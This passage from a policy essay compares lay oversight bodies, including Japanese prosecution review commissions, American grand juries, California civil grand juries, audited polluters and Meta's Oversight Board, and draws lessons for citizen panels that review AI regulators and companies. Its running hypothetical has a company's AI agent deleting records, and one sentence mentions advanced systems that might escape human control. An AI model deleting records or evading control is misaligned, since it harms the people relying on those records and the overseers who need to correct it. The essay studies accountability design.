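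A review commission can also separate one allegation from another. In June 2026 a commission in Kobe reviewed several decisions not to charge Takashi Tachibana, the leader of a political group hostile to the public broadcaster NHK. Jiji Press' *Decision Not to Indict Anti-NHK Group Head Found Inappropriate* (2026) reports that the commission sent back an allegation that he had intimidated a local assembly member, but agreed with prosecutors' decisions not to charge him over alleged defamation and obstruction of business.

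Since 1949, commissions have disagreed with prosecutors on 14 per cent of the suspects for whom they reached a finding. But more than half of those disagreements come from a single affair in the 1990s, when one Tokyo commission considered thousands of suspects over illegal political donations. Without that affair, the rate is about 7 per cent, close to the recent rate.

Very few cases reach a binding vote. From May 2009 to the end of 2025, 66 suspects reached the second stage and commissions ordered the indictment of 16. Only one such order came after 2020, in 2023. Prosecutors made about 118,000 decisions not to charge in 2016 alone, according to a table in Johnson and Vanoverbeke's *The Limits of Change in Japanese Criminal Justice* (2020).

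The threat of a binding vote might still make prosecutors take the commissions more seriously. Hirayama's table, *What Prosecutors Did with Cases That Commissions Sent Back*, allows a rough test. It lists how many suspects prosecutors charged each year after a commission had disagreed with them, and the prosecutors' original stated reasons for not charging. The totals for the years before and after the reform are as follows.

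| Original reason for not charging | Charged after review, 2001–08 | Charged after review, 2010–20 |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutors chose leniency despite enough evidence | 113 of 297 (38%) | 73 of 249 (29%) |
| Not enough evidence | 177 of 728 (24%) | 128 of 863 (15%) |
| All reasons | 297 of 1,093 (27%) | 203 of 1,191 (17%) |

Prosecutors reversed their decisions not to charge less often after the reform, whichever of these two reasons they had given. They may have started to charge the clearest cases without waiting for a complaint, leaving only harder ones for the commissions to send back. But there is little sign of this in their general behaviour, as the share of suspects they charged fell from 43.9 per cent in 2009 to 38.2 per cent in 2016. Johnson and Vanoverbeke think another reform explains much of their caution. In the same month that commissions gained binding powers, Japan began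 to try serious crimes before mixed panels of judges and citizens, and prosecutors became wary of bringing cases they might lose.

In both periods prosecutors were more likely to change their minds about leniency than about evidence, and after the reform they were about twice as likely. Whether to be lenient depends partly on what the public will accept, and prosecutors seem readier to take lay advice on that. Johnson and Vanoverbeke also suspect that some official reasons for not charging shield a case from effective review, which would give prosecutors an incentive to use them. Hirayama's figures fit this. Between 2001 and 2020 commissions sent back the cases of 115 suspects whom prosecutors had cleared on the ground of "no suspicion", and prosecutors charged none of them. An AI regulator could similarly protect its decisions from review by labelling complaints "no incident" instead of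 "not worth pursuing", unless the panel could examine the label too.

### Akashi: a binding vote that came too late

In July 2001, a crowd crush on a footbridge at a fireworks display in Akashi killed 11 people and injured 247. Prosecutors charged several people but not Kazuaki Sakaki, the deputy chief of the local police station. Commissions twice recommended charging him, and prosecutors refused both times.

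The victims' families complained again after the new law took effect. In January 2010 Sakaki became the first person a commission ordered to stand trial. Court-appointed lawyers indicted him that April for professional negligence.

By then nearly nine years had passed, and the time limit for the charge was five. The lawyers argued that the limit had been suspended during the trial of another police officer, because he and Sakaki were joint offenders. In 2013 the Kobe District Court disagreed and ended the case without convicting or acquitting Sakaki. The Supreme Court upheld that decision in July 2016, 15 years after the crush.

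The power to compel a case is of little use if the case expires while people argue about whether to bring it. A complaint about AI could expire faster, since a company may delete its logs or replace the model within months. A panel would need the power to order the company to preserve evidence as soon as a complaint arrived.

### Ozawa: a panel that read a false report

Ichiro Ozawa was one of the most powerful politicians in the Democratic Party of Japan, which won the 2009 election. Prosecutors suspected that he had conspired with his aides to misreport a 400 million yen loan for a land purchase. They charged the aides but decided they lacked the evidence to charge Ozawa. A Tokyo commission twice voted for a charge in 2010, and court-appointed lawyers indicted him in January 2011.

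During the trial it emerged that a prosecutor had written a false report of an interview with one of the aides. The report attributed remarks to the aide that strengthened the case against Ozawa, but the aide's secret recording of the interview showed that the aide had not made them. Prosecutors had given this report to the commission before its second vote.

The Tokyo District Court criticised the prosecutors but did not cancel the indictment. It acquitted Ozawa in April 2012, finding that he might not have understood that the reports were unlawful. The Tokyo High Court upheld the acquittal that November, and the appointed lawyers did not appeal further. By then his party had suspended him and he had left it.

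The commission had an independent adviser and the power to overrule prosecutors, but it relied on them for evidence. Here the false evidence pushed members towards a charge. A regulator that wanted to defend its inaction could just as easily mislead a panel into deciding against action. Panel members need to be able to check important summaries against the original record, which in this case would have meant listening to a recording of the interview.

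### TEPCO: whether executives could have foreseen the tsunami

The largest case followed the March 2011 disaster at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, where an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems and three reactors melted down. Prosecutors declined to charge executives of the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). More than 5,700 Fukushima residents had backed the case, according to World Nuclear News' *Court clears three former Tepco executives*. A commission called for charges in 2014, prosecutors refused again, and in July 2015 the commission made its decision binding.

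In February 2016, court-appointed lawyers indicted the former chairman, Tsunehisa Katsumata, and two former vice presidents, Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro, for professional negligence causing death and injury. Most of the case concerned 44 elderly patients who died during or after the evacuation of a hospital and a nursing home.

The dispute was about what the executives should have expected. In 2002 a government body published a long-term assessment of earthquakes off Japan's coast. In 2008 engineers used it to calculate that a tsunami at the plant could reach 15.7 metres, far higher than TEPCO had prepared for. Muto asked for further study instead of ordering a sea wall. The appointed lawyers argued that proper precautions would have prevented the disaster, while the defence argued that the assessment was too uncertain to act on.

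The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in September 2019, and the High Court upheld the acquittals in January 2023. Katsumata died in October 2024, which ended the case against him. On 5 March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals, ruling that the 2002 assessment was not considered reliable enough for the executives to predict a tsunami of that size, Newsday reports. The appointed lawyers filed no further challenge, and the acquittals became final on 11 March (The Japan Times, 2025).

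The ruling surprised few specialists. Maeda (2025), in *The Supreme Court's Decision in the TEPCO Criminal Case*, says it was to be expected under existing negligence law, since courts have long considered both whether a defendant could foresee the harm and whether they had a duty to prevent it. Ruiko Muto, who led the residents, called the ruling "cold blooded".

The commission had to decide between specialists on a technical point, the task that suits lay people least, and it had to do so knowing that the tsunami had come. A rule written beforehand, such as a duty to act within a year on any official estimate above the plant's design limit, would have left less to argue about. A panel on AI would face the same problem if a developer had set aside one alarming test result among many reassuring ones and the model later caused harm.

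### Whether the acquittals show that commissions overreach

By the end of 2019, courts had given verdicts or rulings on 13 people in nine compelled prosecutions and had convicted two. Johnson and Vanoverbeke report that one paid a fine of 9,000 yen, about $90, and the other received a suspended one-year sentence. The conviction rate was 15 per cent, compared with Japan's usual rate of above 99 per cent.

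In *Prosecution Review Commissions, the Public Interest, and the Rights of the Accused*, Goodman (2013) argued against the commissions before most of these verdicts. He argued that a grand jury protects the accused from the state, whereas a commission gives the state a second way to put someone on trial. Its members consider one event, often a notorious one, and may feel that "someone must pay". Even an acquitted defendant loses years, money and reputation. Prosecutors therefore need to be able to protect unpopular but innocent people, and the commissions take that ability away. Goodman also worried about harm to Japan's politics and foreign relations, and Ozawa's case gave him grounds for the concern about politics.

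The comparison with the usual conviction rate exaggerates the problem. Prosecutors in Japan charge only when they are almost certain to win, so the cases that reach a commission are ones they thought they might lose. Johnson and Vanoverbeke cite lower conviction rates elsewhere, 85 to 90 per cent in Germany and 68 per cent for people charged with felonies in American state courts. If a commission demanded a trial whenever guilt was more likely than not, many of those trials would end in acquittal even if the commission had done nothing wrong.

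But the record is poor even by that standard. Codefendants tend to win or lose together, so it is better to count cases than defendants. Two of the nine cases ended in a conviction. If each case had an even chance of conviction, a result this low would occur about 9 per cent of the time. Nine cases are too few to be sure, but they suggest that the commissions compelled some prosecutions that were more likely to fail than succeed.

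Whether that is a fault depends on what a trial is for. Fukurai sees the commissions as a way to apply ordinary people's sense of fairness to officials and executives whom prosecutors have long protected. He cites a newspaper editorial that welcomed the Akashi indictment because a trial might reveal the facts. The TEPCO trial did this when witnesses described in open court how the company had handled the 15.7-metre estimate. Shareholders used the evidence in a civil suit, and a court ordered former executives to pay the company more than 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court cancelled the award on 6 June 2025, according to CNIC's *News Watch*, but the information revealed at the trial remains public.

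The further claim that the commissions make prosecutors more careful has much less support. Johnson and Hirayama (2019), in *Japan's Reformed Prosecution Review Commission*, conclude that the reform shows citizens can check such decisions in principle but has hardly changed how prosecutors work. Johnson and Vanoverbeke found one hint of an effect. Acquittals became more common in cases that prosecutors themselves brought after a commission objected, so prosecutors may occasionally have charged more boldly to avoid being overruled. This effect is small compared with the decline in Hirayama's table.

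Johnson and Vanoverbeke think the commissions are too timid. In 2019 an Osaka commission reviewed a decision not to charge 38 people, including a senior Finance Ministry official, in a cronyism scandal linked to the prime minister's wife. It found the decision improper but did not find that a charge was proper, which ruled out a binding vote. Prosecutors dropped the case again within months. A Tokyo commission also endorsed a decision not to charge a well-connected television journalist whom Shiori Ito had accused of rape. A civil court later believed Ito and awarded her 3.3 million yen, though under a lower standard of proof than in a criminal trial.

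Goodman proposes a panel of experienced lawyers, independent of the prosecutors, who would have to confirm that the evidence was sufficient and that an indictment would not harm the national interest. Johnson and Vanoverbeke reply that officials have marginalised Japan's lay panels for a century and that such a body would continue to do so. Goodman is more persuasive about the evidence than about the national interest. Lawyers could screen out a case like Sakaki's, in which the time limit was an obvious obstacle, but a general power to protect the national interest would probably shelter the powerful people whom the commissions exist to reach. The Japan News' *Mandatory Indictment System* (2025) suggests making charges mandatory in a narrower range of cases, because defendants often wait years for an acquittal.

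Much of the harm that worries Goodman comes from criminal prosecution, the only thing a commission can compel. A panel on AI could order something milder. In the case of the deleted records, it could require the regulator to investigate and publish the findings, without deciding that anyone should pay a fine. This would bring out most of the facts that a trial might. A mistaken order would take up some of the company's time and require it to produce documents, but it would not leave anyone under threat of prison for nine years.

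### Rocky Flats: jurors who wanted more charges

Federal grand jurors in the United States cannot compel a prosecution, because an indictment needs a government attorney's signature. The jurors who investigated the Rocky Flats nuclear weapons plant near Denver ran into this limit.

FBI agents raided the plant in June 1989, looking for evidence that its operator, Rockwell International, had stored and dumped hazardous waste illegally. A special grand jury began work that August. Its members refused to indict only the company. They also wanted to charge individual employees of Rockwell and of the Department of Energy, which owned the plant. The US attorney, Michael Norton, would not sign such an indictment. Instead, he made a deal with Rockwell in March 1992. The company pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million, and no individual faced charges.

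Norton and his colleagues said that the evidence was not strong enough to convict any individual at trial. They also argued that employees had followed practices that the Department of Energy tolerated or encouraged, so it would have been unfair to single out a few of them. This is a serious defence. The jurors needed only probable cause, while the prosecutors had to consider whether they could prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, so both could have judged the evidence correctly and still disagreed about whether to charge anyone.

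But the public could not assess the disagreement. The jurors wrote a report on their findings, and Sherman Finesilver, the judge who supervised them, sealed it. A Denver newspaper published parts of a leaked copy that autumn, and the court released an edited version in January 1993. Secrecy rules still barred the jurors from explaining what they had heard in the jury room, and some later went to court for permission to speak.

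Under the Japanese procedure, Norton would have had to explain his refusal to the panel, and after a second vote other lawyers would have taken over the case. Norton could not have ended the case by withholding his signature, though the new lawyers might well have lost it, as the lawyers in the TEPCO case did.

### Ferguson: a prosecutor who presented everything

A prosecutor who doesn't want to bring a charge can also use a grand jury to share the responsibility. Critics say this happened after Darren Wilson, a white police officer, shot dead Michael Brown, an unarmed black 18-year-old, in Ferguson, Missouri, in August 2014.

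The local prosecutor, Robert McCulloch, did not recommend a charge. His assistants spent 25 days presenting evidence to 12 grand jurors, who heard about 60 witnesses, including Wilson. Prosecutors usually make a brief, one-sided presentation, so critics concluded that McCulloch wanted the jurors to refuse to indict. His assistants also gave the jurors a Missouri law on when police may shoot a fleeing suspect, part of which the Supreme Court had ruled unconstitutional in 1985. They corrected the mistake weeks later, but not clearly. In November the jurors declined to indict.

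McCulloch replied that the public would have distrusted any selection of evidence, so he had shown the jurors all of it, including witnesses he did not believe. He then released thousands of pages of transcripts, which grand jury secrecy usually prevents.

Later reviews suggest that the jurors probably reached a defensible result. In March 2015 the Justice Department, under a president not suspected of favouring Wilson, concluded that the physical evidence supported much of his account and that the most damaging witnesses against him were unreliable. Wesley Bell, who had defeated McCulloch in an election, reopened the case and announced in 2020 that he could not prove a crime either.

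But McCulloch's method still treated Wilson differently from other suspects. Hearing both sides is a good way to test a case, and Justice Stevens wanted part of this in *Williams*. If prosecutors present both sides only for police officers, the panel screens cases against officers strictly and lets weaker cases through against everyone else. An AI regulator could create the same disparity by giving a panel the full record when it wanted to excuse a large developer and a brief summary when it wanted to fine a small one. The rules on what a panel sees should therefore not depend on the decision the presenter wants.

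### The Breonna Taylor grand jurors

In March 2020 police officers in Louisville, Kentucky, forced their way into Breonna Taylor's flat at night to search it. Her boyfriend, who said he took them for intruders, fired a shot that hit one of them, and officers fired back and killed Taylor. That September a grand jury indicted one officer, Brett Hankison, for endangering the neighbours with bullets that went through a wall, but it indicted nobody for Taylor's death.

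Daniel Cameron, Kentucky's attorney general, whose office presented the case, said publicly that the grand jury had agreed that the two officers who shot Taylor were justified in returning fire. One of the jurors then asked a court for permission to speak, which is rare, and a judge granted it in October over Cameron's objection. The juror said that prosecutors had never explained the law on homicide or self-defence. When jurors asked about further charges, the prosecutors told them there would be none because they did not think they could win convictions.

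Cameron answered that his office had recommended the only charges the evidence supported, because the two officers had been fired on first and Kentucky law allowed them to defend themselves. He added that grand jurors are an independent body and could have pursued other charges. His legal judgement may have been right, but the juror said the members had asked about other charges and the only lawyers in the room had told them no. The members could hardly have agreed that the shooting was justified if nobody had explained the law of self-defence to them.

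A state jury acquitted Hankison in 2022. In 2024 a federal jury convicted him of violating Taylor's rights by firing into her home, though none of his bullets had hit her.

Cameron could present his office's choice as one that citizens had endorsed, because secrecy hid the question he had put to them. A regulator could similarly ask a lay panel to approve a warning letter to the company whose agent deleted the records, and later say that the public saw no need for a fine. To prevent this, the panel would need to know which stronger measures the regulator had rejected and why, have the power to call for one of them, and publish the exact question it voted on.

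## Panels that can investigate and report but not decide

The Rocky Flats jurors wrote a report of their findings, and a judge sealed it. In California, publishing such reports is the main job of a civil grand jury, a panel of residents that investigates local government. The panel cannot compel officials to make the changes it recommends, but they must respond in writing. A panel on AI could also require written responses when it has no proposal to refuse and cannot force a case into court, as panels in Japan can.

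### How a civil grand jury works

California law requires each of the state's 58 counties to have a grand jury every year. In San Francisco, 19 residents drawn at random from a pool of 30 serve from July to the following June. They are volunteers, and the San Francisco Civil Grand Jury's *About Civil Grand Jury* lists the workload as 500 hours or more. Few people with jobs or young children can spare that much time, so the jury is probably less representative of the city than a jury with compulsory service would be.

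A separate grand jury handles the city's criminal indictments, so no prosecutor decides what the civil jury hears. According to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Civil Grand Jury*, civil jurors choose their subjects by supermajority vote. Committees usually investigate, and they can read records, visit facilities and interview officials. The whole jury votes on each report, and a judge checks that it meets the legal requirements before the public sees it.

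Elected officials and heads of agencies have 60 days to reply to a civil grand jury's report, and governing bodies such as a county board have 90. They must say whether they agree with each finding and explain any disagreement. The San Francisco Civil Grand Jury's *Improving Continuity Review for Increased Public Accountability* (2019) lists four permitted responses to each recommendation: they have already carried it out, they will do so by a stated date, they need to study it for up to six months after the report's publication, or they refuse because it is unwarranted or unreasonable. They must explain a refusal, but they don't need anyone's permission for it.

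These juries are therefore free to choose their own cases, but they still get much of their evidence, and sometimes their legal advice, from the officials they investigate. In the Santa Cruz County Civil Grand Jury's *2025–2026 Civil Grand Jury Consolidated Final Report* (2026), the foreperson thanks a lawyer from the county counsel's office for sound advice, "legal and otherwise", and the county's technology staff for their support. County counsel also represents the county government. If the jury wanted to criticise a contract with an AI supplier, its adviser might work beside the lawyers who had approved that contract.

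There is no sign that this went wrong in Santa Cruz. But Lookout Santa Cruz reports that the county's previous jury had moved from criticising agencies to praising them, including for their cybersecurity. The agencies may well have earned the praise, but outsiders would have more reason to believe it if the jury had technical help from outside the county and an independent lawyer, like the one Hawaii gives its grand jurors.

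### San Francisco's report on AI

In June 2025 San Francisco's jury published *Techs in the City: Government's Opportunity to Seize the AI Moment*. The jurors had their usual powers to read records and interview officials, but jury reports do not name the people interviewed, so outsiders cannot tell whose account influenced the jurors most.

The jury found that worry about AI's risks had made the city too cautious. It also found that letting each department manage its own technology had slowed the adoption of new tools, hampered purchasing and made it harder to enforce standards on quality and privacy. It criticised the Committee on Information Technology, which coordinates the city's technology policy, for having too little authority and too few technical leaders.

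Mayor Daniel Lurie and three city offices replied on 11 August. The San Francisco Mayor's Office (2025) accepted every finding except the one about the committee, which it rejected outright. The table shows its answers to six of the jury's 17 recommendations.

| What the jury recommended | Official answer | What the city said |
|---|---|---|
| Publish an AI strategy by June 2026 | Will do | Staff were working on one |
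| Make departments' technology heads meet the Department of Technology regularly | Done | Departments were already working together |
| Adopt a plan to bring more technology teams into that department | Needs analysis | Proposals would follow by spring 2026 |
| Let the chief information officer reject unsuitable purchases | Refused | The city already reviewed purchases |
| Abolish the Committee on Information Technology | Refused | It would be better to strengthen it |
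| Give the director of emerging technologies a seat on the committee | Will do | Staff would draft the change in the law |

Of the 17 recommendations, the city said it had carried out five, would carry out five more, needed to study one and would not carry out six. The ten acceptances exaggerate the jury's influence. All five answers marked as done mainly described things the city was already doing. One of the five promises, about technology staff in other departments, only referred readers to the answer that promised analysis. That leaves four promises that the jury might have influenced. The analysis was due months after the legal deadline, which fell in December 2025.

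The duty to answer did expose a weakness in the city's position. The city wholly disagreed that a lack of authority was making the committee fall short, but defended keeping the committee by saying it would benefit from "enhanced authority". The San Francisco Board of Supervisors, the county's governing body, was more consistent. In its *Board Response* (2025), all 11 members voted to disagree only in part, keep the committee and add the new seat by the end of the year.

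A refusal also doesn't prove that a jury's report had no influence. The city turned down the jury's main recommendations on purchasing, but according to the industry group sf.citi, it later planned a two-year pool of approved firms that could run small AI trials for departments. Nobody outside the city government can say whether the jury influenced that plan.

### What the city did next

In July 2025, before the city had formally replied, Lurie made Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot Chat available to about 30,000 employees. The City of San Francisco's *Mayor Lurie Brings AI Technology to San Francisco Government* presents the launch as building on the jury's recommendations, and the trade publication Government Technology says it delivered on them. But Lurie was very probably going to launch it anyway, because a six-month pilot with more than 2,000 employees had ended in February and the city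 already had the licence. The jury's report gave him a citizens' endorsement for the decision.

An ordinance that predated the report gave city departments until January 2026 to list the AI systems they used. The jury wanted the city to simplify the inventory's questions and publish performance measures alongside it. Shum Preston, a privacy specialist, wrote in an opinion piece for The Voice of San Francisco that only eight of more than 50 departments had submitted anything. The health department listed 18 systems, including one that detects strokes. Copilot did not appear, probably because the ordinance exempts tools used only for internal administration.

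The Department of Technology was among the departments that reported nothing, even though it was running the Copilot launch. Some of the others may have had nothing to declare. The chief information officer explained that there was "no gavel to bang on the table" to make departments comply.

### Whether the jury was independent, deferential or right

The mayor's enthusiasm might suggest that the jury told him what he wanted to hear. Lurie had been in office for less than six months when the report appeared, so the finding that the city had been too cautious was mostly a criticism of his predecessor, and he could agree with it without hurting himself politically.

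The mayor's agreement with many of the jury's findings is weak evidence that the jury was trying to please him. A deferential jury is unlikely to have asked him to abolish a committee of department heads, and the San Francisco Mayor's Office (2025) also agreed with many of the findings in *Failed Vision*, the same jury's report on street safety.

Deference to the Department of Technology is harder to rule out. Several recommendations would have given that department more staff or more control over what others bought. If jurors learned about the problem mainly from its officials, they may have adopted its view of the other departments. The department joined in refusing the recommendations on purchasing, which is some evidence against this, but the report names no interviewees, so the question remains open.

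Later events support the jury's criticism of how the city managed its technology. Most departments submitted nothing to a mandatory inventory, and the official in charge couldn't make them comply, which is the kind of weakness the jury had described.

The finding about excessive caution is less convincing. The pilot's headline result was a saving of up to five hours a week, but employees reported the savings themselves, and the figure does not account for mistakes the AI tools made. After the jury had reported, Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told The Voice of San Francisco that the city's newly revised guidelines asked employees to watch for bias that only statistical analysis can detect. A city can be slow to adopt AI and also bad at checking it, and speeding up adoption without improving the checks could do harm.

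On balance, the jury seems to have been independent of the mayor and right about management. Its argument for moving faster depended on a benefit the city had measured only loosely and a risk it had barely measured.

### How often officials keep their promises

Nobody appears to have measured how often officials carry out the recommendations of California's civil grand juries. The best recent figures come from the Sonoma County Civil Grand Jury, which in 2026 followed up 16 recommendations from 2018 to 2024 that earlier juries had left unresolved. It marked eight as fully carried out, one as partly carried out and four as declined. The other three were still under study or had received no answer.

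The list excludes recommendations that officials had already carried out or refused, so half is not an overall success rate. The labels are also unreliable. An earlier jury had asked the sheriff to lower the jail shop's prices to grocery-store level. The sheriff's office explained why prices were high and promised no reduction, yet the follow-up marks the recommendation as fully carried out. Counting it as a refusal lowers the total from eight of 16 to seven.

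Even when a real improvement follows a jury's report, the jury may not have caused it. One jury asked for a plan to cut the health department's vacancy rate to 10 per cent or less, and the rate fell from 15.1 to 8.4 per cent in about a year. But health and personnel officials had been meeting about recruitment since 2023, before the jury reported. A backlog of property assessments also shrank, although the county had declined to pay for extra staff to clear it.

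San Francisco's 2019 study looked at 606 responses that juries had requested over four years. Most arrived roughly on time, but 72, about 12 per cent of the total, promised action or analysis without a date or were past the date they gave. In the worst case, a jury had asked for outside experts to review the police crime laboratory after a series of scandals. In 2016 city officials recorded the recommendation as implemented, although they admitted in the same letter that nobody had bid for the work. No review took place. The contradiction went unnoticed for almost three years because the city's auditor did not follow up on anything marked as implemented.

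Other counties have had similar trouble. In Orange County, 15 per cent of respondents were late and 20 per cent of replies were vague or incomplete, according to *Grand jury reports some county agencies far behind in follow-up duties* (2017), a press report republished by the California Grand Jurors' Association. The Mendocino County Civil Grand Jury's *Continuity Report* describes a county board that claimed to have carried out a recommendation but did not say what it had done, even when the jury asked. Jurors serve for only a year, so the people who know a subject best usually leave just as the answers arrive. The Riverside County Civil Grand Jury admits in *Continuity Brings Accountability* (2020) that the county's juries had not published a follow-up for 23 years.

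False or careless answers are a particular risk with AI because outsiders may not know that a system exists. California's state agencies must report their high-risk automated systems every year. The journalist Khari Johnson (2026) found in *California admits using high-risk AI* that the agencies reported none in 2025 and six a year later, including some they should have reported the first time.

### A sheriff who refused

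In 2026 Riverside County's grand jury called for an independent civilian body to oversee the county's jails. It reported that 29 people had died in custody between the start of a state investigation in 2023 and April 2026. According to HSJ Chronicle's *Grand Jury Calls for Jail Oversight as Bianco Rejects Findings* (2026), Sheriff Chad Bianco responded that "we will not implement any of their recommendations concerning oversight". He called the report inaccurate, attributed most of the deaths to causes such as overdoses, suicides and violence between inmates, and argued that state regulators and court-ordered monitors already supervised the jails. He can meet his legal obligation by repeating this in a formal reply with reasons.

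However, Bianco cannot settle the matter alone. The jury addressed its main recommendation to the county's Board of Supervisors, which had declined in July 2025 to create an oversight body but could still change its mind. According to the Marin County Civil Grand Jury, officials in Marin said they had carried out, or would carry out, everything a 2021–22 jury recommended on oversight of the sheriff. Both counties have the same duty to respond, so local politics probably explains the difference. A report is most useful to people who already have the power to act and need a reason or public pressure to do so.

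### Being made to answer and being stopped

A duty to answer can deal with inaction, which a veto can't. If a regulator closed the complaint about the deleted records, a civil grand jury for AI could investigate and make the regulator explain publicly why it had let the company keep running a faulty agent. A mistaken recommendation would also do little damage. In 2024 a San Francisco jury asked for a formal working group on illegal fireworks. The mayor replied, in the City of San Francisco's *Fiscal Year 2023-24 Civil Grand Jury Report Recommendations* (2025), that existing meetings were enough and that an annual report would take staff away from operations. If the mayor was right, the city avoided setting up an unnecessary group.

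A duty to answer the panel's report is a good remedy when the panel might be wrong about a technical matter, the problem will still be there in three months, and someone else can act if the answer is inadequate. It suits a regulator's general policy on complaints or a city's plans for buying AI.

A panel that can only investigate and report doesn't suit a decision that takes effect quickly and is hard to reverse. A civil grand jury may take most of a year to report and then wait another two or three months for replies, by which time a developer could have released a model and replaced it. If the developer has published the model's weights, the files that let other people run it, it can't recall them. In such cases a panel needs the power to stop or at least delay the release. One compromise would be to bar the developer from going ahead until it had answered the panel's questions in writing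 and an independent specialist had checked the facts. A mistaken objection would then delay the release by days or weeks but could not block it for good.

California's juries could not impose even the milder remedy on an AI company, because they cover only local government. A San Francisco jury could ask why the police use a system that listens for gunshots, but has no authority to investigate the private firm that makes it. Companies also don't face voters, who might punish an official for a poor answer. A panel on AI would need a law that gave it access to company records, obliged companies to answer and set a penalty for false or missing answers. Otherwise it would rely on companies' consent, as outside reviewers of AI companies often do.

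## Capture: who appoints, pays and informs the reviewers of AI

According to premise 3 of the sceptical argument, a lay panel on AI would depend on the developer or the regulator as grand jurors depend on the prosecutor. Outside experts already review AI companies, and the terms they work under are a fair guide to what companies would offer a lay panel if the law let companies set the terms.

A captured reviewer has come to serve the body it reviews, perhaps because that body appoints it, pays it, gives it access or could dismiss it. This is a different problem from depending on that body for evidence. The members of the Tokyo commission that read a false report about Ichiro Ozawa were honest, as far as anyone knows, but they depended on prosecutors for evidence. An engineer who can open every log at an AI company has plenty of evidence, but may still soften a finding because the company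 decides whether to renew the engineer's contract. Giving a captured reviewer more evidence won't help, nor will choosing reviewers by lot if they see only what the company shows them.

### Pollution auditors who worked for the polluters

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested what happens when reviewers stop working for the firms they review. A 1996 court order required plants that could pollute heavily to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports. But plants could still shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about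 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change this arrangement at 233 randomly chosen plants out of 473. At these plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits, typically ten days after the auditor, to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the study, the colleges also checked a sample of these plants without warning the auditors.

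| | Plant hired its own auditor | Auditor assigned, paid centrally and checked |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the colleges | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Share of breaches that auditors missed or hid | about 65% | about 14% |

The new terms cut false reports of compliance by 81 per cent. The last row of the table gives a rough but direct estimate of d, the share of bad cases that a reviewer catches, which could not be estimated from the approval record of grand juries. If every false report favoured the plant, as the calculation assumes, d for the auditors rose from about 35 per cent to about 86 per cent.

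In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of terms at once. These firms reported higher pollution at the plants where the researchers had assigned, paid and checked them, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people. Those plants responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones polluted less.

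Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts support one another, because a plant could undo the effect of a generous fixed fee by bribing the auditor if there were no checks, and auditors would still gain from a reputation for leniency if they weren't randomly assigned. There is some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped on its own. About 30 per cent of plants filed no report in the first year, both under the new terms and in the comparison group.

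The checks would be the hardest part to copy for AI, whereas random assignment and central pay need no new science. A second laboratory can measure the same chimney a week later and find out whether the auditor was right. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science of verifying and auditing AI companies lags behind the talk about it, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an advanced system might try to escape human control. Without such methods, two honest reviewers could disagree, and paying them for agreement might only teach them to copy each other. But much of a safety report consists of test scores that a second team could reproduce if it had access to the model.

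### What Meta decided without its Oversight Board

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, created its Oversight Board to hear appeals over posts that the company had removed or, from 2021, left up. Meta took more care than most companies do to keep its reviewers independent. It put $130 million into an irrevocable trust in 2019 and promised another $150 million in 2022. Trustees manage the money, and Meta can't dismiss a member over a ruling. But Meta chose the first four co-chairs, who then helped it choose the other members.

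The board overturned Meta in 14 of the 20 decisions it counted in its annual report for 2021. It had picked those cases from more than a million appeals, and it looks for difficult ones, so the figures don't show how often Meta was wrong, but they do make it hard to argue that Meta has captured the board's members.

Meta must obey the board's ruling on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. On general policy, the board can only make recommendations. Meta must answer these within 60 days, the same deadline California gives elected officials to answer a civil grand jury's report.

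The board also depends on Meta for evidence. In January 2021 the company, then called Facebook, asked the board to review the suspension of Donald Trump's accounts but did not mention cross-check, a programme that gave posts by prominent users extra review before removing them. When the board asked about cross-check, the company said that it applied to a small number of decisions. That autumn the *Wall Street Journal* used documents from a former employee, Frances Haugen, to show that the programme covered millions of users. The board then complained publicly that Facebook had not been fully forthcoming, and later wrote a long opinion criticising the programme. The board was independent enough to complain, but it would probably not have known the scale of the programme without a leak.

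In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosen its rules on hateful speech. These were probably its most important changes on content in years, but it did not refer them to the board first. Its promise to obey the board's rulings on single posts did not require it to consult the board before changing its rules. In April the board criticised Meta for acting hastily and asked it to assess the effects on human rights.

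### Reviewers who resigned and reviewers who lost their posts

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an ethics board of outside experts in 2018 to advise it on AI. The following year it accepted the board's advice not to put face recognition on its cameras. In 2022 the board voted eight to four against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Board members begged Axon to hold back, but it responded to the shooting by announcing that it would develop Taser drones for schools, a more ambitious plan than the trial the board had rejected.

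Nine members resigned in June, and Axon paused the project. Public criticism may have influenced the company as much as the resignations did. A reviewer can resign only once, and afterwards the company is free to choose more agreeable advisers. The Axon members had enough information and were willing to say no, but they had no power to make the company wait.

The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board had official backing, but its position was no more secure. President Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it brought together officials and experts from private companies to investigate serious hacks. It could not compel anyone to give evidence, but in its 2024 report on a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service, the board blamed a series of avoidable errors and called the company's security culture inadequate. Microsoft had published an unproven account of how the hackers obtained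 a crucial key, and corrected it only after the board repeatedly asked about it.

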